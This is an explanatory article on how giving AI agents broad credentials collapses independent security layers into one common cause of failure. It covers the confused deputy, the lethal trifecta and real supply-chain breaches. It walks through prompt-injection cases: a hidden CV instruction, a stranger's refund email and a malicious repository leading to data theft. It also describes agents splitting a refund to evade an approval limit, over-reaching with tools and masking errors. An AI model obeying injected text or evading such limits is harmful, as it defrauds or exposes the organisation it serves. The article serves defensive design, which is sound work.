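# Single points of failure when AI agents are given access to an organisation's systems

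## What is a single point of failure, and when are security layers independent?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops a service or defeats the protection around it. Engineers look for such components in bridges, power stations and computer networks, and usually try to remove them by adding a second component or barrier. The same problem now arises when organisations give AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, access to their email, files, databases and payment systems. Organisations normally protect these systems with several separate barriers, including logins, permissions, network boundaries, division of duties, human review and logs. An agent that holds the passwords and keys for many systems may already be past several of these barriers when something goes wrong. The remaining protection then depends on whether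 the barriers are independent in the precise sense used in probability.

### Stopped services and fallen protection

The most familiar use of the term concerns availability, meaning whether a service keeps running. In January 2016, part of the Nipigon River Bridge in Ontario failed. The Trans-Canada Highway has no detour at that spot, so road traffic between eastern and western Canada stopped for several days. A company that runs its website on one server has the same weakness, and the usual fix is redundancy, in this case a second server that can take over.

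A security failure can remove protection without interrupting the service. Suppose one administrator's password opens the payroll, the customer database and the backups. If a thief copies it, the thief can read all three while salaries still go out on time and the website still loads. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), explains why such failures stay hidden. People rarely attempt unauthorised access in normal use, so a mechanism that wrongly allows it may produce no complaints, whereas one that wrongly refuses access soon does.

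Reliability and security also need different fixes. Adding a second server makes a service more reliable because either server can do the job, but a second lock improves security only if an intruder has to open both. A spare copy of the customer database makes the service more reliable but also gives a thief another place to steal the data. A system can therefore have a backup for everything and still have a single point of failure in its security.

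### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the security counterpart of redundancy. It puts several layers between a mistake or an attacker and any harm, so that harm occurs only if they all fail. A layer is a barrier that can stop or limit harm, such as a permission check or a human review.

The term "defense in depth" comes from the trench systems of the First World War, as Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts in *Defense in Depth*. The engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford borrowed the military language for their "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958. The modern definition, in the NRC's *Defense in depth*, requires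 "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense", so that safety never depends on a single layer, however robust.

Independence is the hardest part of that definition to satisfy. A second security layer is worth adding only if it would still work after an attack or fault that defeats the first.

### The arithmetic

A company might use three security layers to stop false payments: an employee must log in to the finance system, the system pays only suppliers on an approved list, and a second employee reviews each payment. If each layer fails 1 time in 20 when a false payment tests it, the failure probabilities p1, p2 and p3 are each 0.05.

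Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. For independent layers the probabilities multiply:

p1 × p2 × p3 = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

If three mediocre layers fail independently, they can together work as well as one very good layer, because their failure probabilities multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Ten independent techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together only 1 time in 10 billion, which is far less often than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

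Now add a common cause, meaning one event or weakness that defeats several layers together. In the finance example it could be the administrator's password. Whoever steals it can log in, add a supplier to the approved list and record an approval in the reviewer's name. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives a formula for this situation with two barriers. With a third layer added it becomes:

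P = q + (1 − q) × p1 × p2 × p3

P is the probability that all three layers fail. The letter q stands for the probability that the common cause occurs and defeats all of them at once. With probability 1 − q it does not occur, and the layers then have to fail separately, each with its own p. If q is 0.01:

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99.

The company thought a false payment would get through 1 time in 8,000, but the true rate is about 80 times higher. Although q is only a fifth of the failure probability of any one layer, it has a large effect because the formula multiplies the layers' probabilities together, which gives 0.000125, and then adds q in full. Since q is 80 times as large as that product, nearly 99 in every 100 total failures come from the common cause.

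More layers of the same kind hardly help, because they shrink only the part of the sum that is already negligible:

| Layers, each failing 1 time in 20 | All fail, no common cause | All fail, common cause of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 80 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 99 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,200,000 | 1 in 100 |

By contrast, halving q, the probability of a common cause, reduces the chance that all three of the company's layers fail from 1 in 99 to 1 in 195. The ten AI safety techniques have the same weakness as the finance department. If a common cause has a 1 in 100 chance of defeating all ten, they protect about as well as a single technique.

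Safety engineers often express this as the beta factor, which *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) defines as the share of a component's failures that are common-cause. In the finance example, each layer fails about 6 times in 100, and the common cause accounts for 1 of those 6. An engineer who studied one layer at a time would find that five in six failures were unrelated to the shared password, and might reasonably make fixing the password a low priority.

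### When layers count as independent

Sakharov calls the formula illustrative. It simplifies by treating the common cause as all or nothing and by taking q as known, although most of the work is in finding out what the layers share. His examples of shared dependence are a sensor, a power supply, a communication network, a software process and a maintenance procedure. In his account, an engineer can judge a component's independence only relative to the other barriers and for a particular way of failing. The LHC has several monitoring systems that measure different physical quantities, but they may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam, in which case their variety would not help if that equipment jammed.

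This variety is called diversity, and it is the usual remedy for common causes of failure. Building the second layer from different technology makes a flaw in the first less likely to recur. In Sakharov's view, diversity can support independence but does not guarantee it. Even an independent layer may be too weak, or act too late, to prevent the harm.

Layers can also fail together with no shared component at all, because some cases are hard for every layer. Suppose half of all false invoices are clumsy and get past each of three checks 1 time in 100, while the other half are skilful and get past each check 9 times in 100. On average each check still fails 1 time in 20. All three fail 1 time in about 2,700, however, three times as often as multiplication of the averages predicts. (The assumption of independence also breaks down for separately written versions of a program, as Littlewood,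 Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity*.)

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, maintain that a probabilistic approach is valid for security, even though attackers do not fail at random as equipment does and will look for the shared password. They also note the common argument that redundancy without diversity is useless against systematic attack. Their position seems right as long as the probabilities represent what the defender does not know, such as who will attack and what the attacker has already learned. Such probabilities are very hard to estimate. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related point about the effort an attack takes. An intruder who cannot defeat a mechanism directly waits for an accident or searches for an error, and nobody can say reliably how long the search will take. The figures of 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 99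 are therefore poor forecasts for any real company, but they are useful for showing which part of a design to spend money on.

*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear industry, reports that these failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy, and that they contribute heavily to the risk of running nuclear power plants. There is less evidence about AI agents. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as a key unanswered question whether the protective layers around agents fail independently enough for defence in depth to give real assurance.

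### Two keys and small permissions

Computer security adopted these ideas early. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial includes separation of privilege among its eight design principles, and they credit it to an observation by R. Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is stronger than a lock that needs one, because the owner can make different people, programs or organisations responsible for each key. A single mishap, successful lie or disloyal keyholder is then not enough to open the lock. Banks use this arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. The benefit lasts only as long as the keys are kept apart. If one person carries both, the lock works exactly as before, but a single theft is enough to open it.

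Another of the eight principles is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The military rule of "need-to-know" is the same principle applied to people.

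Organisations often grant more permissions than are used, and the difference is called the permission gap. For example, a program that produces a weekly sales report needs to read only one table. If its account can read and delete every table in the database, the gap is every permission except reading that one table. The gap causes no problems on an ordinary day, so it tends to persist.

Separation of privilege makes a single failure less likely to get through, and least privilege limits the damage if one does. Another principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. In the formula, this means keeping q small. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of any of the eight principles as a warning to review the design and make sure the trouble is accounted for, rather than as a breach of an absolute rule.

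### Hardy's compiler

Protection can fail even when all permissions are set correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which Hardy called a "nearly true story". It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX.
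2. Staff wanted statistics on which features of the programming language customers used. The compiler stored these in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to the files in that directory.
3. The same directory held a file called BILL, with the company's billing information.
4. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One of them had come to know the name of the billing file, and typed it in.
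5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found that it covered SYSX, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system's check worked as designed and correctly found that the compiler was allowed to write there. It did not check the customer's permissions, which would not have allowed the write. The compiler was a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. A program's authority is everything it can cause to happen with the access it holds.

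Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. Tymshare gave it a licence for the statistics, and the customer gave it authority for the debugging output. The compiler could not indicate which it was using for a given file, so the operating system accepted whichever one sufficed.

He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list of refused names. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s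 and "or"s.

Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and proves the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing a name, so a customer who has no ticket for BILL cannot point the compiler at it. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, but neither his diagnosis nor his remark about when the error arose depends on the product. He remarked that the compiler's code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone gave the compiler a broader licence for an unrelated purpose.

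### Agents, tools and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is an operation the agent can invoke in another system, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The model only produces text. When that text names a tool and supplies the details, the software around the model carries out the operation and returns the result as text. The model then uses the result to choose its next step. For most tools, the software must also present a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a system. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A system's operator publishes a list of the system's tools with a description of each, and an agent that follows the standard can use them without a custom connection.

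Suppose an office manager tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from the cleaning company. The agent searches the manager's mailbox and opens the message with the invoice. It looks up the cleaning contract in the accounting system and finds that the amount matches. Then it creates the payment, sends the cleaning company a confirmation and files the invoice. The task required tools in three or four systems and a credential for each. The agent's authority is everything it could have caused with those credentials and tools, which is far more than the payment of one invoice.

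Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material, such as an invoice from outside the company, and follows text in it as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

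Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data, and the database executes them. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart, which databases allow but language models don't. A language model receives the manager's request and the stranger's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train models to give priority to genuine instructions, mark outside material as data or try to detect attacks. David C grants that such measures make an attack harder, but he doubts that any of them will ever solve the problem completely, and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed, at least in principle, because an operating system can bind a file name to the right to write to that file. On this view, the designer of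 a system that uses a language model has to assume that the model will sometimes be confused, and limit the harm that can result. If an agent can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

For the cleaning invoice, that means the mailbox, the accounts and the payment system together. The remaining margin is the separate protection that would still work if the agent failed. For example, the bank might hold every payment to a new account until a second person confirms it by telephone. If the bank accepts confirmation by email instead, and the agent can send mail from that person's account, the agent can confirm the payment itself and no margin remains.

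## How does giving an agent access turn several layers into one?

An AI agent rarely has to break through a security layer, because the organisation has usually already given it the logins and permissions that the layer checks for. How much protection this removes depends on what each layer did when people did the work.

An invented company, a kitchen equipment wholesaler, has 80 employees. Its support clerks can read and change the customer database but cannot make payments, while its accounts clerks can make payments but cannot change customer records. Everyone uses email and the shared files. When a customer asks for a refund, a support clerk checks the order and forwards the request, and an accounts clerk pays the money into the bank account on the customer's record.

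The company then connects an AI assistant to all four systems: email, shared files, the customer database and the payment system. Every department will use the assistant, so its account in each system needs enough permissions for every department's tasks. The assistant answers employees' questions, works through the support mailbox without waiting for anyone, and can complete a refund by itself.

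### Login, permissions and network boundaries

A login stops anyone without a password from giving orders to the company's systems. It checks identity once, at the start, on the assumption that whoever signed in is also the source of the requests that follow, which is nearly always true for a clerk at a desk. But the AI assistant stays signed in all day, and its requests can originate in anything it reads, so a stranger can give orders to the systems by sending an email, without signing in.

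Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that current authentication methods establish who is connecting but not what that party will do next, so an agent with a valid credential can depart from its task a moment after the check. The problem is worst with static API keys, fixed strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone who has the key can use it. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains, the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over, or a genuine call from an injected one. The wholesaler's payment system receives the same request whether the agent is acting on an accounts clerk's request or on instructions in an email. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as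 having their own identities.

Permissions in each application kept the support clerk out of the payment system and the accounts clerk out of the customer records. The administrator of one application could set its permissions without thinking much about the others, because each employee's job limited what that person could do elsewhere. Each application still enforces its own permissions after the assistant arrives, but the assistant can combine the permissions it has across all of them. If it can read from and write to four systems, it can move information from any of them to any other, which creates twelve routes that nobody at the company approved. One administrator let the assistant read customer records and another let it send email, so it can now email the customer list to anyone. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same point about documents in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*,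 a survey of the field. They argue that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it, so each boundary needs its own decision.

Even a careful list of an assistant's permissions may understate its access. According to Otsuka and colleagues, once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server (the program that offers a system's tools), it can use every tool on that server without a further check for each. Tools may also hold their own credentials. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count these among the reasons why an agent's real authority can exceed what the organisation issued to it.

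Network boundaries, such as a firewall, stopped outsiders from connecting to the customer database, and filters on outgoing traffic looked for customer data leaving the network. Both depend on harm crossing the boundary in a recognisable form. But the assistant already works inside the firewall. A stranger's email reaches it through the mail server like any other email, and every later connection to the database is internal and comes from an approved program. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that agents can also combine data from several tools and escape outgoing filters that do not inspect MCP messages. The firewall remains as effective as before against an attacker who tries to connect directly.

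*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader loss of the boundaries where designers can enforce rules. An ordinary computer has these boundaries between levels such as the hardware, the operating system and the individual program, but an agent goes straight from a sentence to a tool call, with "no layers in between".

### Division of duties, human judgement and logs

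At the wholesaler, one clerk requested a refund and another paid it, so a dishonest or gullible clerk could not do much alone. This is the benefit of Saltzer and Schroeder's lock with two keys, but it works only if different people hold the keys, and the assistant can now both request a refund and pay it.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of change by counting the fewest participants who can together bring about a given outcome, such as a paid refund or a deleted file. The paper applies this method to three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes. One of the agents is OpenAI's Codex, which has a "full access" mode and two modes with approval. In the modes with approval, 597 of the outcomes were achievable, and 279 of those required both the agent and a reviewer, who was the user in one mode and a second language model in the other. With full access,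 the agent could bring about all 599 alone. The number of achievable outcomes therefore rose by only two, while the average number of participants per outcome fell from 1.47 to 1.

Similarly, the wholesaler could always pay refunds, so an inventory of what its systems can do would look the same before and after it added the assistant. A second copy of the assistant would not restore the division of duties if either copy could do the whole job. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement replication of authority, and distinguish it from separation, where the work cannot proceed without both.

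Some of the company's protection came from employees' judgement rather than any system or written rule. An accounts clerk who sees that a customer's bank details changed yesterday might telephone the customer before paying, though no procedure requires it. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an article prompted by attackers taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, argues that much real-world authorisation has always depended on the discretion of the people between a request and the system, rather than on software. A company that automates the steps it knows about will unintentionally drop the clerk's check, because nobody wrote it down. The assistant may provide some protection by refusing requests it finds odd, but its judgement comes from the same model that the stranger is trying to mislead by email, so it is likely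 to fail when the company needs it.

Organisations are removing such hand-offs quickly. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. About a quarter had seen AI connect to a system without security approval, and similar shares had seen it reach data it should not have, or start an action that nobody had approved. These figures are self-reported and do not show how serious the cases were.

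Logs limit the harm after a payment has been made, because an investigator can use them to find out who did what and undo it. This works only if the name on an entry belongs to the person who decided on the action. After a false refund by the assistant, the email system has an entry for a message opened, the database has one for a record changed, and the payment system has one for money sent. All three entries give the assistant's name, and nothing in them connects the payment to the message. Otsuka and colleagues describe both problems in systems built on MCP, where the records are scattered across tools and a tool call carries no reference to the request that justified it. If the assistant uses an employee's own access token instead, the log gives the name of an employee who may have been away at the time. The trade publication TechNation reports that guidance published by six national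 cyber agencies in May 2026 also lists "obscure event records" among the risks of AI agents. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Suppose a stranger emails the support mailbox, posing as a customer. The email includes instructions for the assistant to replace the customer's bank details and refund a recent order.

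| Layer | When clerks handle the email | When the assistant handles the email |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The stranger has no password and depends on the clerks to act | The stranger has no password, but the assistant is already signed in everywhere |
| Permissions | The support clerk can change the record but cannot pay | The assistant can do both |
| Network boundary | The stranger cannot reach the database from outside | The assistant reaches it from inside |
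| Division of duties | The stranger has to fool two clerks | The stranger has to fool only the assistant |
| Human judgement | Either clerk may notice the new bank details and telephone the customer | Nobody looks at the refund unless the company has added a review |
| Logs | The entries name two clerks, who can explain what they did | The entries name the assistant, in three separate logs |

The layers now have a common cause of failure, because they all fail if the assistant follows the instructions in the email. In the formula for layers that fail together, q is therefore at least the probability that this happens.

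### The lethal trifecta

The refund email works because the agent reads a stranger's text while it has access to a powerful tool. The language model receives the employee's request, the stranger's email and descriptions of the available tools as a single run of text, called its context. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from the authority to permit it. An email may properly supply an order number, and a staff directory may settle which of two addresses is correct, but neither can authorise a payment. Clerks make this distinction all the time, but nothing in the context enforces it.

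*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that data theft requires an agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, a stranger can put an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent can follow it by collecting private data and sending it out of the company. Removing any one of the three closes this route.

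Email alone can supply all three parts of the trifecta. A mailbox is full of private messages, anyone can add text to it by sending an email, and it can be used to send data out. The wholesaler's assistant was therefore exposed to data theft before the company connected anything else, and the other connections mainly increased what a thief could take. The trifecta describes only data theft, so the payment system is a separate risk. A false payment requires only untrusted text and a tool that moves money.

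Examining the assistant's actions one at a time also misses the danger, because reading a customer record and sending an email are each normal. Parkinson and colleagues describe the trifecta as "a property of what is held together, not of any single call", and a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two accordingly limits the combination. MCP makes the combination more likely, in Willison's view, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Each supplier may have made its own tool safe, but no supplier controls what a customer connects it to. Software companies usually fixed the early cases by closing the channel that could carry data out. Willison considers the possible channels almost limitless, so a company that turns off outgoing email may not have closed them all.

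Willison is just as wary of products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks. The arithmetic supports him. An attacker can try again with different wording, and if each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of passing the detector, the chance that at least one of 50 emails gets through is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

### Forty tools for a two-tool task

An example from software development shows how far an agent's authority can exceed its task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects through MCP to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in projects called repositories. A common type of access token gives the agent roughly 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in any repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues (reported problems and requests) in one repository. The agent needs two read-only tools in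 that repository to do this. If the user has access to 50 repositories, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task requires two.

Researchers have reported an attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish the contents. Willison notes that a single set of tools supplied the whole trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. According to Shen and colleagues, the usual technique of isolating programs from one another did not help because the agent itself held the privileges.

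Parkinson and colleagues believe that a token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failed build, which requires write access, and then to work on a different repository. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to how agents differ from ordinary apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance and other people can check the list against the code. An agent's task may change with every sentence the user types, so nobody can list the right permissions in advance.

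Broad access is easy to grant, and it tends to stay in place. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Only a quarter of survey respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, fewer than chose any other control.

### Deception, error and unwanted initiative

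An agent with broad access can do the same damage for different reasons. Someone may deceive it, as in the refund email. It may also make a mistake, or pursue its task in a way nobody wanted.

An agent can do damage by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose the wholesaler has two customers called Jansen, and the assistant opens the wrong record. It refunds the wrong order, writes to the wrong person and files a note that makes its actions look consistent. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, describes how small errors grow over a long task because an agent bases each step on the results of earlier ones. Even without this compounding, a longer task is more likely to go wrong. If a refund takes 20 steps, and each has a 99% chance of going right as long as the earlier ones did, the assistant completes the refund without error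 only 82% of the time (0.99^20 = 0.82). A filter for malicious text would catch none of the other 18%, because nobody wrote anything malicious.

An agent can take unwanted initiative even when it has understood its instructions. Suppose a manager has to approve any refund above €500, and an employee tells the assistant to clear all overdue refunds by Friday. The assistant finds that it can pay a €900 refund as two payments of €450. Most clerks would know that splitting the payment defeats the purpose of the rule, even if the rule does not mention it. Xu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an agent optimises a measurable target and drifts away from what its user intended. Agents also choose over-privileged tools when weaker ones would be enough. In tests with 544 scenarios, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases.

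The payment system receives a valid request in all these cases, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for the others. Better detection of hostile text would not have helped either Jansen, and a more accurate model might be better at finding ways around the €500 rule. A daily limit on the total the assistant can pay would reduce the damage whatever the cause.

### Do agents only inherit old weaknesses?

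Some security specialists argue that little of this is new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The security company Quarkslab built and tested a medical assistant that could open patients' records, and similarly concluded that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". Its remedy was a few lines of ordinary code in the tool that compare the requested record with the logged-in patient's identity. Even Stack Overflow's alarmed article calls the failure at Meta an ordinary engineering gap.

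Much of the objection is correct. Excessive permissions, shared passwords and missing checks are all older than AI agents, and Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy without any language model. A company that had always practised least privilege would have less access to give an assistant. Ordinary code can enforce a simple rule, such as that patients may see only their own records, whatever the model does.

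Such a check does not always help the wholesaler. Its support clerks may open every customer's record, so if the assistant is working for a clerk, a check on the clerk's rights will pass. The tool receives no information that a stranger's email prompted the request, so the agent's own weakness matters here. David C doubts that any measure will cure that weakness, and adds that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly point out that if a model used to enforce security rules correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can still exploit the remaining 1%.

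The six national agencies also warn of new risks. In its announcement of their guidance, the US agency CISA (2026) names privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps. Privilege escalation and accountability gaps are decades-old problems in computer security, so the list gives the objection some support. The agencies' practical advice is compatible with either side. According to TechInformed, they warn organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

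The idea of inheritance does not account for the independence of the layers. Suppose three employees independently check each refund request, and each misses 1 false request in 20, like the layers in the finance example. All three would miss only 1 in 8,000. If the assistant takes over all three checks, is as easy to deceive as each employee was, and can be defeated on all three by one deception, then 1 false request in 20 gets through. That is 400 times as many, although no single check has become weaker. To do as well as the employees, the assistant would have to accept only 1 false request in 8,000. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the employees' checks would not be fully independent.

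## Which shared services can fail for many agents or companies at once?

The kitchen equipment wholesaler decides which systems its assistant may use, but it does not run most of the services behind the assistant. An AI company supplies the language model, and other outside companies may handle sign-ins or store access tokens. Many businesses rely on the same suppliers, so one failure can affect all of them at once.

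Four shared services matter most for agents. A connector links an agent to a customer's other applications and stores the tokens that give access to them. A gateway receives requests from a company's agents and forwards them to language models, using a key for each model supplier. An identity provider checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other applications. The model supplier runs the language model.

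| Shared service | If it stops | If an intruder controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Agents cannot reach the applications it links | The intruder can enter the linked applications of every customer |
| Gateway | Agents cannot reach any model | The intruder has the keys for every model supplier and can read the requests |
| Identity provider | Nobody can sign in, and agents cannot get new tokens | The intruder can sign in to every linked application as anyone |
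| Model supplier | Every agent that uses its models stops | The intruder can read what agents send and change what they do |

Sharing a service doesn't necessarily increase the risk to any one company. Suppose 700 companies each store their own tokens, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of having them stolen in a given year. On average, seven companies a year lose their tokens. If all 700 instead use one connector with the same yearly chance of a theft, the average is still seven a year, but all 700 lose their tokens together, on average once in 100 years. A company that considers only its own risk has no reason to care about the difference, and may even prefer the connector because a specialist might guard tokens better than it could.

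### The connector: Salesloft's Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers, sales and support cases. The connection uses OAuth, a standard way to give one application access to another. An administrator signs in to Salesforce and approves Drift, and Salesforce issues Drift a token to present whenever it needs the data. This has the advantage that Drift never learns the administrator's password.

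Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's threat intelligence group (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker took records of users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main target. The attacker could use them to reach systems that nobody had connected to Drift.

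One theft at a supplier bypassed the separate login controls of hundreds of companies. Those controls, however strict, did not help, because each customer's administrator had already passed them when approving Drift, and the resulting token worked for whoever held it. The theft did not depend on a flaw in the core Salesforce platform.

Narrow permissions limited part of the damage. The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker could not reach a company's other mailboxes.

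Nothing in Google's account suggests that anyone deceived the chat agent or that its language model made a mistake. The same theft could have happened with any connected software, which supports Cosgrove's argument that agents inherit old risks. Agents add to the problem mainly because each new one tends to need more stored tokens.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, twelve days after the first known theft. Stolen tokens stay useful for that long because organisations leave access switched on. An O'Reilly article cites a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners, in which 91% said that at least half of their privileged access (access with powerful permissions) was always on. Only 1% had fully introduced access that lasts only as long as a task. CyberArk, which ran the survey, sells products for managing privileged access.

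A service with access to many customers' systems can also expose one customer to another even if no tokens are stolen. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes a flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security service that scans customers' cloud accounts. Two instructors at the security training company SANS reported the flaw in February 2024. Under certain conditions, it let outsiders see one customer's security findings. Defender was a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but its authority covered many companies' accounts.

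### The gateway: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway that thousands of companies use, according to Hartman, and it can hold keys for dozens of AI services. Programmers can run it as a separate service or include it in their own software as a package, which they download from PyPI, the public library of Python packages.

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two versions of the LiteLLM package with code that stole credentials. They were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other computers. It also searched the settings where programs commonly keep their keys for AI services. A company that installed either version could therefore expose its cloud accounts and databases, as well as lose its access to language models.

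Anyone whose software fetched one of the two versions was exposed. Some may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it automatically as one of their components. Companies that had set their software to use only an earlier version were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's cloud service and its official ready-made gateway.

Hartman cites an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities and argues that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in one place. LiteLLM's account supports this only in part. Companies running the official gateway had concentrated their credentials in this way, but they were not affected. The attack spread because many companies automatically installed the same package on machines that held credentials. The attack is therefore better evidence for the danger of shared software than for the danger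 of keeping many keys in one gateway, although it could have been evidence for both if it had reached the official gateway.

LiteLLM believes that the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner in its own publishing process. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), written by the firm that first reported the attack to PyPI, says that the project owner's account closed a public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that an attacker had very likely taken over the owner's accounts. If so, users who relied on the project's own page for warnings were trusting the attacker. PyPI could still stop the downloads because it is a separate organisation.

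### The identity provider

Many organisations let employees sign in once, through an identity provider, to reach their email, files and other applications. Agents can have accounts there too. If an employee leaves or an agent misbehaves, an administrator can disable one account instead of searching through every application.

A fault in an identity provider can also bring down otherwise largely unrelated services. Around the start of September 2026, a fault in one shared identity component took down nine Microsoft services, and the email service Exchange Online was still recovering two days later. Such a fault is worse for a company than losing only an agent, because employees cannot sign in to do the agent's work.

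An intruder who controls the identity provider can also get around approval rules. If the wholesaler required a second employee to approve each large refund, the assistant and that employee would probably sign in through the same provider. The intruder could then request the refund as the assistant and approve it as the employee. Disabling an account does not always end its access, because a connector such as Drift may already hold a token that an administrator may have to revoke separately in the application that issued it.

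### The model supplier

According to OpenAI, a routine software update caused an outage of more than 15 hours on 9 and 10 June 2025, Pacific time. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. The update restarted network software on many of the servers that run the models, and those servers lost their connections. Spare servers of the same kind would have been little protection, since they would presumably have received the same update. OpenAI had no emergency tool to reconnect the servers quickly, and it has since switched off automatic updates on them.

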